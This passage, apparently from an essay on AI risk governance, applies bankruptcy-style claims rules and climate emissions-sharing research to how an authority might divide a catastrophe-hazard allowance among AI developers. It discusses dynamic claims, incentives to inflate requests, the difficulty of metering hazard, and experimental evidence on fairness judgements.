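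Both papers suggest that negotiators may find it easier to agree on principles than on tonnes. They cite research suggesting that countries cooperate more readily when they do not know how a deal will affect them. But published forecasts remove most of that uncertainty. Negotiators can see from the 2016 table that Asia would receive 570 Gt under CEL and 250 Gt under CEA, and Duro and colleagues themselves predict which regions would lobby for which rules. An AI authority would do better to choose its rule before any developer knows what the others will request.

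More recent climate research often bases shares on population and past emissions instead of claims rules. *Climate Fairness and Growth*, a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, gives everyone an equal share of cumulative emissions. It finds that most advanced economies have already used more than their share, so their remaining budgets are strongly negative. The claims model cannot represent this result, because it never gives negative awards. On changemakr.asia, researchers who published a study in *Nature Communications* describe a similar comparison of equal per-person shares with each country's past emissions plus its "future emission claims".

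*Navigating the black box of fair national emissions targets* puts the remaining carbon budget at roughly 5 times 2024 emissions for a 1.5 °C limit and 25 times for 2 °C, but reports no agreement on what each country should contribute.

Past emissions count against a country because carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere. But if Developer 3 creates 48 units of hazard this year and no catastrophe happens, those units do not reduce what is available next year. The exception is a project whose danger persists, such as a model that the developer has released and cannot recall. The authority would have to count that project's remaining hazard in every later year.

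### When awards change the next claims

The carbon studies above forecast all claims in advance, but an award can change the claimant's later claims. *Allocating CO2 emissions* (2023), by Heo and Lee, models this as a *dynamic claims problem*. In each period, every country claims the emissions it would produce without a limit, and a rule divides that period's budget. A country's award affects its national income, which affects its next claim. Heo and Lee compare five rules by the convergence between countries, equality and efficiency of the growth paths they produce.

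AI developers could be in a similar position if revenue from a permitted hazardous project helped fund a larger one. Suppose each unit awarded this year adds half a unit to the developer's request next year, and E stays at 80.

| Rule | Awards this year | Requests next year | Awards next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 8, 24, 48 | 24, 72, 144 | 8, 24, 48 |
| CEA | 20, 30, 30 | 30, 75, 135 | 26.7, 26.7, 26.7 |
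| CEL | 0, 10, 70 | 20, 65, 155 | 0, 0, 80 |
| Talmud | 10, 30, 40 | 25, 75, 140 | 12.5, 33.8, 33.8 |

The proportional rule keeps the developers' shares constant because all requests grow by the same percentage. CEL gives Developer 3 the entire allowance by the second year. Under the Talmud rule, Developer 1's award grows by a quarter each year until it reaches an equal share in the sixth year. An authority that compares rules only by their first-year awards could therefore unintentionally help create a monopoly.

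Inflating a request also becomes more profitable. If Developer 2 asks for 120 units instead of 60 under the proportional rule, it gains 12.9 units this year. Those units help it expand, so even an honest request next year would be about 78 units instead of 72. An audit that corrected only next year's request would not remove this advantage.

### Emissions can be metered

The most important difference between the two cases is that governments can measure emissions. Duro and colleagues use International Energy Agency statistics on fuel combustion, which break emissions down by groups of countries and show the global total rising from 23.2 Gt in 2000 to 33.5 Gt in 2018. If a region received 283 Gt and emitted 400 Gt, the excess would appear in the statistics, whether or not its original claim had been honest.

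No such record exists for catastrophe hazard. Suppose Developer 2 receives 24 units a year but creates 60. It would have about a 94 percent chance of causing no catastrophe in a century, compared with 98 percent if it complied. Even a hundred years without a catastrophe would therefore be very weak evidence of whether it had kept to its award. The authority would have to infer the hazard from the developer's models, safeguards and procedures, with the same uncertain methods it used to assess the request.

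Climate scientists use probability to convert a temperature limit into a total number of tonnes, and every country can then count its own tonnes, but in the AI case each request and award is itself a probability estimate. The carbon studies therefore help more with choosing a rule than with enforcing one. Independent forecasts could replace developers' own figures as claims, but the forecasters would find AI risk just as hard to quantify.

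### What people choose in experiments

If negotiators cannot settle on axioms, they might look to public opinion. According to Thomson, researchers can study it by asking people to judge particular divisions, choose among rules, or negotiate over real money. He expects the answers to depend on how the researchers describe the problem, whether the subjects have a stake in it, how large and unequal the claims are, and which society the subjects live in.

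Gächter and Riedl (2006) used more than one of these methods and got different results. When subjects judged numerical divisions, the proportional rule had more support if the claims were similar, while support for CEA grew as the claims became more unequal. The proportional rule also did well when subjects chose among rules. When they negotiated with a partner and kept what they won, CEA fitted the results better, possibly because a negotiator with a small claim can refuse a deal just as easily as one with a large claim, which moves the outcome towards an equal split.

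An authority that surveyed the public might therefore find support for proportional division, while developers negotiating among themselves might move towards CEA. Requests of 20, 60 and 120 are quite unequal, so even survey respondents might favour CEA more than they would if the requests were 60, 65 and 75.

Herrero, Moreno-Ternero and Ponti (2010) asked subjects to choose among the proportional rule, CEA and CEL. A large majority chose the proportional rule, which served as a coordination device in the experimental game. Its popularity is therefore harder to interpret, because people who want to coordinate may choose the rule they expect others to choose, whether or not they think it is the fairest. How the researchers framed the problem also affected how strongly subjects preferred the proportional rule.

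Bosmans and Schokkaert (2009) tested framing more directly with a questionnaire about two scenarios. In one, a bankrupt firm could not repay people who had invested different amounts. In the other, there was too little money to pay retirees their promised pensions. Respondents were more likely to favour nearly proportional divisions for the firm and more equal ones for the pensions. Overall, the proportional rule came closer to their choices.

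An official could make a risk allowance resemble either of Bosmans and Schokkaert's scenarios by describing the requests as investment plans that deserve support in proportion to their size, or as demands on a scarce public resource that everyone should share. Both descriptions leave out the people whom the projects would endanger. In both scenarios the claimants compete only for money, so respondents never had to decide whether someone who wants to impose more danger should receive more permission.

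As of 2014, Thomson knew of no study that asked people which axioms they endorse. The experiments he describes show which awards or rules people prefer, but not whether they would accept what those rules do when the total, the claimants or the claims change. The experiments also give subjects the claims as fixed. Someone who thinks 8, 24 and 48 is a fair division under fixed claims might reconsider after learning that the developers had chosen their own claims.
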